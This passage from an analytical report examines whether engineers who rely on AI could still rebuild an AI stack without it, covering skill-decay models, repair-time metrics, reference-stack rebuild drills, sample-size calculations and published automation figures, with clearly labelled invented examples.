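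Palcuie worries that engineers will stop gaining this kind of experience. If Claude finds the fault and suggests returning to an earlier version of the software, the person who approves the change may learn nothing. Junior engineers would get less practice on the easy faults that prepare them for hard ones. He also fears that systems will grow more complex as code becomes easier to produce, which would lengthen a rebuild even if nobody's skills declined. He describes the problem as unresolved and gives no figures for how long his team takes with or without Claude.

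Developers' reactions to losing AI are even harder to interpret. Claude was unavailable for about half an hour on 10 September 2025. Slashdot's *Developers Joke About 'Coding Like Cavemen' As AI Service Suffers Major Outage* (2025), which reproduces an Ars Technica report, quotes one developer who joked about having to write code "like a caveman from December 2024". In the comments, one reader claimed that productivity had risen during the outage, another that colleagues who relied on AI had lost their programming ability within months, and a third that real developers had not noticed the outage. Nobody timed any work, and people with strong opinions were the most likely to comment. The outage was also too short to reveal much, because developers could take a break until the service returned.

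People may also misjudge their own skills. Ehsan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people using AI believed they were improving while they became dependent on AI. Asking engineers whether they could still rebuild the stack might therefore miss a real loss of skill as easily as exaggerate one.

### A model of losing and regaining skill

Park and colleagues try to predict how skill changes when people delegate work to AI. In their model, *H* is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of work the person delegates. Skill changes over time according to

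d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning, at a rate set by *α*. People learn only from the work they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. The second part is forgetting, which has a rate set by *β* and increases as people delegate more. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate.

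In a rebuild without AI, people delegate nothing, so *D* = 0 and only the learning part remains. Solving the equation gives the time to get from skill *H*₀ back to skill *H*₁:

*t* = ln{[(*H*₁ + *ε*)(1 − *H*₀)]/[(1 − *H*₁)(*H*₀ + *ε*)]}/[*α*(1 + *ε*)].

This gives the following times for a return to 90 per cent of full skill. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that *α* is 0.1 a month.

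| Skill left when AI is lost | Time to reach 90% | If *α* = 0.1 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8/*α* | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.2/*α* | 22 months |
| 10% | 4.3/*α* | 43 months |
| None | 6.7/*α* | 67 months |

Park and colleagues call recovery from near zero extremely slow and give it a timescale of 1/(*αε*), which is 100/*α*. Once people do all the work themselves, the model implies a recovery about 15 times faster than that, because they learn faster as their skill returns instead of staying at their initial rate. Recovery would still be far too slow to help within the two-week maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) in the invented example, unless engineers learn much faster than in the illustration.

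In the model's simulations, people keep most of their skill until AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert human performance. Beyond that threshold their skill collapses, from an average of 0.59 when AI is at 85 per cent to 0.16 when it is at 90 per cent. The simulations assume that AI can do 70 per cent of people's tasks, that people feel moderate social pressure to use it, and that it fails 5 per cent of the time. AI performance is an average of scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, which have little to do with whether engineers can rebuild an AI stack. By that measure, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023.

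The model is also based on little data. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate separately for education, medicine, navigation and aviation, each time from a single observed decline, and they acknowledge that this leaves no data to test the fit. For medicine, they used the Polish colonoscopy result, so if busier clinics caused that decline, the medical forgetting rate is wrong. A larger test compares the model with 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries. The model fits well with only three adjustable numbers, but the test uses internet adoption in place of AI use, and many other things changed in schools over the two decades it covers.

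Park and colleagues also predict that requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI would preserve 92 per cent more skill than in their baseline simulation. Practice is likely to help preserve skill, but the simulation is not evidence of this because the model assumes it. The 92 per cent figure depends on learning and forgetting rates that nobody has measured for engineers who maintain AI stacks.

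### Whether firms would pay to keep the skill

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers when it functions but sometimes fails. The firm decides how much of the work to route through people. In the model, involving them more lowers output now but leaves them more skilled in the next period.

When workers cannot change employers, the firm involves them only because it may need them when AI fails. It involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. When workers can move and pay is standardised, they prefer jobs that build valuable skills, and firms compete by offering such jobs. This can shift investment in skills towards the most skilled workers. But if workers care little about which jobs build more valuable skills, firms invest less than they would if nobody could leave.

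More reliable AI reduces the need for a fallback. Suppose, in a simplified version of the model with no competition for workers, that involving an engineer reduces output this year by 2 per cent of its normal level and raises what the engineer could produce unaided next year by 20 per cent of normal output. The firm gains only if AI fails more than 2/20, or 10 per cent, of the time. Very few firms would expect AI to fail that often. In the full model, more reliable AI does not always lead firms to involve engineers less, because people may learn most from a system that usually works but occasionally fails.

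Singh and colleagues measure the damage from a failure as lost output on a task. A company that lost its whole AI stack could also lose its customers, which would justify more practice than the simple calculation suggests. The model treats each worker separately, but a rebuild needs a group that together understands every component. A firm could involve many engineers in its data pipeline, keep their skills high, and still have nobody who could write the trainer. The model also assumes that the firm knows how much skill its workers will gain, but a real firm could not know this without testing them.

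### How much of this applies to a rebuild

Some evidence suggests that rebuilds will be slower where engineers delegate most of their work to AI and rarely ask for explanations. The evidence is stronger for new staff, because several randomised trials found that people learned less when AI did the work for them. It is much weaker for experienced staff, because there are serious alternative explanations for the main study's result and the Norwegian follow-up found no lasting loss.

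None of this evidence supports a forecast of how much slower a rebuild would become. There is no reason to think that engineers' speed would fall by the same proportion as the Polish detection rate, about 21 per cent. If it did, the invented team's 120 hours of human work would become about 152, still within the 168-hour rebuild objective. The effect could be larger, because a team that no longer understands how its chips communicate may be unable to train a model at all, whereas a doctor who misses one adenoma can go on to the next patient. It could also be smaller, because a rebuild team has days or weeks to relearn what it has forgotten, and one member may remember what another does not.

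Rebuild times could also grow for reasons unrelated to lost skill, for example because the stack has become more complicated or the engineers who built it have left. They could fall if AI helps people write better documentation or teaches new engineers well. A company whose engineers now approve most changes without reading them closely has good reason to run a timed rebuild soon, while people who wrote the earlier versions by hand are still there to take part.

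## Tracking whether human rebuild times are growing

Mean time to repair (MTTR) can fall while people working without AI get slower, because it averages all repairs, including those that AI makes. A company that relies on MTTR to check whether its engineers are losing skill could therefore miss the decline.

### How AI distorts the MTTR

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days. A repair like this lowers the mean time to repair (MTTR), but it doesn't measure how long an engineer would now need to do the same work alone.

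Suppose, in an invented set of records, that people made 100 repairs in one year and averaged 10 hours each. Two years later, AI makes 80 of the repairs in one hour each, and people make the other 20 in 20 hours each. The MTTR is now

(80 × 1 + 20 × 20)/100 = 4.8 hours.

The overall average repair time has halved, although the average repair by a person has doubled to 20 hours. That increase doesn't prove that people have become slower, because AI may have taken the easy repairs and left them the hard ones.

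AI can also raise the MTTR by preventing faults. Anthropic has Claude review proposed changes to its code, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If the bugs that AI prevents are mostly quick to fix, the remaining repairs will take longer on average, whoever makes them. The simulations in *Measuring Incident Duration* hold the number of incidents constant, so they do not capture this effect.

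A timed rebuild without AI avoids these problems because people do all the work and the evaluator chooses the task. But a rebuild may take longer than it did two years ago because the stack has grown. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of that code replaces older code, but a stack that changes so quickly could be much harder to rebuild after two years, even if people's skills have not declined.

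### Rebuilding an old stack alongside the current one

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by having each team rebuild two stacks in every round, meaning each set of attempts under the same rules. One is the *reference stack*, a version that the organisation freezes at the start. The other is the current stack. This design is a proposal, and there appears to be no published example of its use on an AI stack.

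Besides the code, the organisation has to freeze the surviving materials that teams receive, the acceptance test, the time limit and the rules on outside help. Half the teams should start with the reference stack and half with the current one, to balance the effects of task order.

In the invented example, the reference stack is the current stack in the first round, so one rebuild serves for both. The typical team, measured by the geometric mean, takes 120 hours of human work. Two years later the results are as follows:

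| Stack | First round | Two years later | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 120 hours | 150 hours | 1.25 |
| Current | 120 hours | 240 hours | 2.0 |

The reference stack has not changed, so the factor of 1.25 describes a change in how quickly people do the same work. The current stack takes 240/150 = 1.6 times as long as the reference stack in the same round, and this describes the change in the system. Together they account for the whole increase:

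1.25 × 1.6 = 2.0.

The rebuild would take 30 hours longer if only the people had changed, and 72 hours longer if only the system had changed. The other 18 hours of the increase arise because slower people are working on a larger task.

The owner could not meet the 168-hour rebuild objective by training engineers alone. Training that fully restored their original speed would cut the time for the current stack only to 240/1.25 = 192 hours. Simplifying the stack to its original size would cut the time to 150 hours, which meets the objective.

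However, the factor of 1.6 may reflect more than changes in the system. If AI wrote most of what the organisation has added since the first round, the engineers may never have learned those parts. That would lengthen the rebuild of the current stack but not the reference stack, and the evaluator would attribute the extra time to a change in the system.

Timing an outside team that knows neither version can help distinguish the effect of unfamiliarity from that of size. Suppose outsiders need 300 hours to rebuild the reference stack. If they need 480 for the current one, it takes them 1.6 times as long too, and is probably larger or more complicated. If they need only 330, most of the insiders' extra time probably comes from not knowing the new parts. One outside team would give only a rough answer, since it might happen to be better at one of the two rebuilds.

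### Practice, old tools, new staff and leaks

The factor for the reference stack measures a change in people only if nothing else about the task has changed. Four things could easily make that assumption false.

Practice can hide a decline in skill when the same team repeats a rebuild. If practice cuts the team's time by 20 per cent while a decline in its general skill adds 25 per cent, the measured time changes by a factor of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0, and the evaluator sees no change.

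New teams have not had this practice, but comparing three of them with three returning teams would give only a very rough estimate of its effect. With a standard deviation of 0.6 in log time between teams, the ratio of the two groups' typical times would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.6 either way. A better approach is to ask some teams to repeat the reference rebuild a month after their first attempt, before their skills have had time to decline. The time they save is probably close to the most that practice could save after two years, because by then they will have forgotten some details. If the repeat takes 20 per cent less time, and two years later the teams take as long as they did on their first attempt, the true slowdown is probably between zero and 25 per cent.

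The organisation could also freeze two or three reference stacks and give each team a different one in each round. The evaluator would then have to rotate the stacks between teams to measure how much harder some stacks are than others.

**Obsolete tools.** A frozen stack may need unmaintained software and discontinued chips. Suppose teams in the invented example spent 20 of the 30 extra hours searching for old software libraries. Without those hours, the factor falls from 1.25 to 130/120 = 1.08. The remedy is to store the installers, libraries and manuals with the stack, keep a few of the original machines, and log any time teams still lose to old tools.

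Even with these precautions, a reference stack eventually becomes obsolete. Engineers who have never used its programming tools would take longer to rebuild it, but the organisation may no longer need that skill. The organisation should then choose a new reference stack and have teams rebuild both the old and the new one in the same round. In the example, the current stack of the second round can become the new reference. If people take 1.2 times as long to rebuild it two years later, rebuild time has grown by a factor of 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 due to changes in people since the first round. Errors in each factor carry over into the product, so the organisation should replace the reference only when it has to.

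**Staff turnover.** Turnover can lengthen an organisation's rebuild times even if none of its engineers gets slower. Suppose half the teams have been replaced since the first round, the remaining teams still take 120 hours, and the new ones take 180. The geometric mean is about 147 hours, almost the same as the 150 in the example.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that junior roles make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. Hiring fewer juniors could make rebuild teams faster for a few years, because the average engineer would be more experienced, but it could later leave the company short of replacements.

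An evaluator should therefore keep two series of rebuild times. The first follows the same people and shows whether they are getting slower. The second uses a new random sample of current staff each round and shows what the organisation can do now. If the second rises and the first doesn't, the cause is probably hiring or departures.

A team may share its scripts with colleagues who will attempt the rebuild in a later round. The evaluator can keep solutions to the reference stack in restricted storage, ask new participants what they have seen, and change small details, such as the order of data fields, so that a copied script would fail.

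For the current stack, the organisation should add good notes from an earlier rebuild to the surviving materials and let the next team use them, because they would also help after a real loss. Any time the notes save is a real improvement.

### How many teams a trend needs

The number of teams depends mainly on whether the same ones return. Let *r* be the factor by which rebuild times have really changed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent chance of reporting a change in either direction when there is none, an evaluator who uses different teams each time needs

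*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*²/(ln *r*)²

teams in each round, where *σ* is the standard deviation of log time between teams. With *σ* = 0.6 and a 20 per cent rise, this is 2 × 7.84 × 0.36/0.0332, or about 170.

The formula agrees well with a simulation in *Measuring Incident Duration*. For incidents with a log standard deviation of 1.25, the formula gives about 2,200 incidents in each group to detect a 10 per cent reduction. In the simulation, 2,000 in each group were enough to detect it 76 per cent of the time.

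If the same teams return, only the variation in how much they change matters. The formula becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*ᶜ²/(ln *r*)²,

where *σ*ᶜ is the standard deviation of the change in each team's log time. The invented example uses 0.2 for this.

| True rise in rebuild time | Different teams, per round | Same teams | Same teams, corrected for small samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 170 | 10 | 12 |
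| 25% | 114 | 7 | 9 |
| 50% | 35 | 2 | 5 |
| 100% | 12 | 1 | 3 |

The correction accounts for estimating the variation from the same few teams. It would add only about one team to each figure in the second column.

Rebuild times would have to almost triple before an organisation that recruits six new teams for each round had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. If the same six teams returned each time, it would have the same chance of detecting a rise of about a third. In the invented example, an organisation with six returning teams would therefore almost certainly detect the doubling for the current stack, but it could easily miss the 25 per cent rise for the reference stack.

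The value of 0.2 is optimistic. If luck affects each attempt independently, a value of 0.2 implies that luck typically changes a team's time by only about 15 per cent. If the standard deviation due to luck is instead 0.3 on each attempt, the standard deviation of the change between two attempts is 0.42, and the evaluator needs about 43 returning teams to detect a 20 per cent rise. An organisation should estimate this variation from its own repeat attempts before promising to detect small changes.

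Running two tasks in each round also takes a lot of human work. In the second round of the example, each team needs 150 + 240 = 390 hours, so twelve teams with four people on duty throughout would use 18,720 person-hours. Freezing only one or two components as the reference would take less work, but it would not measure changes in people's ability to integrate components.

### Measures of how much work AI does

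If rebuild times grow, the owner will need a measure of automation over the same period to judge whether automation is responsible. Anthropic publishes the share of its merged code that Claude writes, and an R&D Automation Index introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Singh and colleagues cite a figure for Google from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, has some of the newest figures from any laboratory.

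| Company | What the measure counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged lines of code attributed to Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Google | New code that AI generates and engineers approve | About 50%, late 2025 | About 75%, 2026 |
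| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete alone | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |

All four are the companies' own figures, and they measure different things, so nobody should read the table as a ranking.

Anthropic counts only lines of code that reach production. It says that its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps, and that the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated code that no person wrote. Its leaders have estimated Claude's share at 90 per cent or more for a broader category that includes scripts and experimental code. A company could therefore appear to automate more of its work by switching to the broader definition.

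AI can write a large share of code without greatly raising productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce very low-value code. If much of the new code is like this, people might be able to leave it out of a rebuild.

The R&D Automation Index measures AI involvement in tasks rather than lines of code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work measured was at AL3 or above, and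 none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records for July 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026). The tasks were sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

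All these measures describe what AI does rather than how much practice people still get, which is their main weakness for evaluating rebuilds. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours interactively for every hour an employee worked. That ratio could rise because agents take over people's work or because they do work that nobody would otherwise have done. If agents are only adding work, engineers might write as much code by hand as before.

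OpenAI's figures are more useful here because they separate kinds of work. Its agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. If people lose skills they no longer practise, OpenAI's engineers might become slower at monitoring training runs well before they become slower at writing code to serve models, and a single figure for the whole company would not show the difference.

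Surveys are a weak substitute for these records. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised another survey of model use, partly for its sample size and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk. The safest measure for rebuilds is probably the hours each engineer has spent on each component without AI, taken from work logs where possible.

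### Two rising lines do not establish a cause

Suppose that in three yearly rounds, AI's share of the invented organisation's code is 5, 50 and 80 per cent, and the current stack takes 120, 170 and 240 hours to rebuild. The correlation between AI's share and rebuild time is 0.98. But if the number of staff rose from 100 to 140 and then 200, it would correlate with rebuild time even more closely. Almost anything that grew steadily over the three years would correlate strongly with rebuild time.

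Three points are also very little evidence. By the usual test, two unrelated series of three random values would have a correlation of 0.98 or stronger, in either direction, about 13 per cent of the time. A high correlation is even less surprising when both series rise steadily.

Outside experts with access to a company's records have trouble attributing changes to AI too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but considered that share highly uncertain.

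Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic may publish more itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a November statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company would release its own analysis in the coming weeks.

An organisation can get better evidence by comparing components that it automated at different times. In the invented example, suppose AI took over work on the trainer after the first round, while people kept writing the data pipeline by hand. On the reference stack, the trainer's rebuild time rises from 90 to 126 hours, a factor of 1.4, and the pipeline's rises from 40 to 44 hours, a factor of 1.1. If both times would otherwise have grown by the same factor, automation multiplied the trainer's rebuild time by 1.4/1.1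 = 1.27. That assumption would be poor if, for example, the company's best training engineer had left between rounds.

Random assignment would remove most of these doubts. The organisation could pick half its teams at random to work without AI one day a week, then compare how much each group's rebuild times changed. If the change had a standard deviation of 0.2, the organisation would need about 20 teams in each group to detect a 20 per cent difference. Few companies have 40 teams that could rebuild an AI stack, so several companies would have to pool their results.

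### When people refuse to work without AI

Any trial without AI also needs willing participants, who have become harder to find. METR (2026) explained in February why it no longer trusted its attempt to measure how AI affects programmers' speed. Its first trial, in early 2025, had found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a second trial, which collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

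More developers now declined to participate because they did not want to work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers left tasks unfinished when METR did not allow AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

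AI reduced task times by an estimated 18 per cent among returning developers and 4 per cent among new ones, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the real benefit is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study were those AI was expected to help most.

In a rebuild trial, the same refusals would probably hide a slowdown. Suppose every team initially needs 120 hours. Two years later, 40 per cent of teams still write code by hand and take 120 hours, while the other 60 per cent rely on AI and take 200 hours without it. The geometric mean across all teams is now 163 hours, a rise of 36 per cent. But if all the teams that code by hand volunteer and only one in six of the others do, the volunteers' mean is 133 hours, a rise of 11 per cent. As refusals increase, the trend could look flat while most of the workforce gets slower.

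The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If the organisation cut the pay for taking part, as METR did, the fastest engineers might be the first to decline because they have other work to do. An evaluator who changes the pay between rounds cannot tell whether rebuild times changed because people's skills changed or because different people took part.

METR is considering several changes, including shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers do not choose. It also considered assigning each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole study, but expects that more developers would then refuse to take part. Tasks in a rebuild trial are already fixed, so people can't withhold the hard ones, but they can still refuse to take part or give up halfway.

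Unlike METR, an employer can choose engineers at random and make the rebuild part of their paid work, as companies do with fire drills. It should still let people decline and publish how many do. A team that gives up counts as an unfinished attempt.

### What to publish after each round

The template below shows what the invented organisation could publish after two years. All figures are invented, and the intervals assume six returning teams and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the change in log time.

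| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stacks | Reference frozen in the first round; current version two years later |
| Starting materials and test | Same rules in both rounds, with full lists attached |
| Participation | 36 engineers invited, 12 declined, 24 took part in six teams |
| Completion | All six teams finished both stacks |
| Reference stack | 120 to 150 hours, factor 1.25 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.54) |
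| Current stack | 120 to 240 hours, factor 2.0 (1.62 to 2.47) |
| Change in the system | Factor 1.6 (1.30 to 1.97) |
| Practice | Repeat attempts after one month were 10% faster |
| Obsolete tools | 6 of the 150 hours |
| AI's share of merged code | 5% to 80%, counted by the organisation itself |
| Rebuild objective | 168 hours, missed by 72 hours on the current stack |

The practice entry matters because practice can make the growth in rebuild times look smaller than it is. If practice still saved the teams 10 per cent of their time after two years, the factor for the reference stack would have been 1.25/0.9 = 1.39 without that saving. The organisation should also attach each team's own times, since a small slowdown across all six teams calls for different help than one team getting stuck while the other five stayed the same.

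### Rules for an early warning

The organisation should decide in advance which results will require action. For the current stack, it can adopt the rule that if the typical rebuild time exceeds the objective, it will simplify the stack, improve the documents or train more people, regardless of what caused the increase.

A rise on the reference stack calls for an investigation, and the threshold depends on how many false alarms the organisation will accept. With the same six teams and a standard deviation of 0.2, the chances are:

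| Investigate if the reference factor is at least | False alarm when nothing has changed | Alarm when the true factor is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 12% | 94% |
| 1.15 | 4% | 85% |
| 1.20 | 1% | 69% |

A threshold of 1.15 is a sensible starting point. An investigation takes far less work than a round of rebuilds, so an organisation whose rebuild times are already close to its objective might prefer 1.10. If practice makes returning teams faster, the threshold should be lower still.

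Between rounds, the organisation can keep a list of who has repaired each component without AI in the past year, and arrange a short drill on any component with fewer than two names. It should also investigate if the share of engineers who decline to take part rises sharply, because the next round may then underestimate the slowdown.

Rounds also have to be frequent enough. If rebuild times double in two years, they rise by about 41 per cent a year, and a rebuild that takes 120 hours now will take more than 168 hours after about 11 and a half months. The organisation in the invented example met its objective comfortably in the first round and would have missed it within a year, but it found out only after two years.
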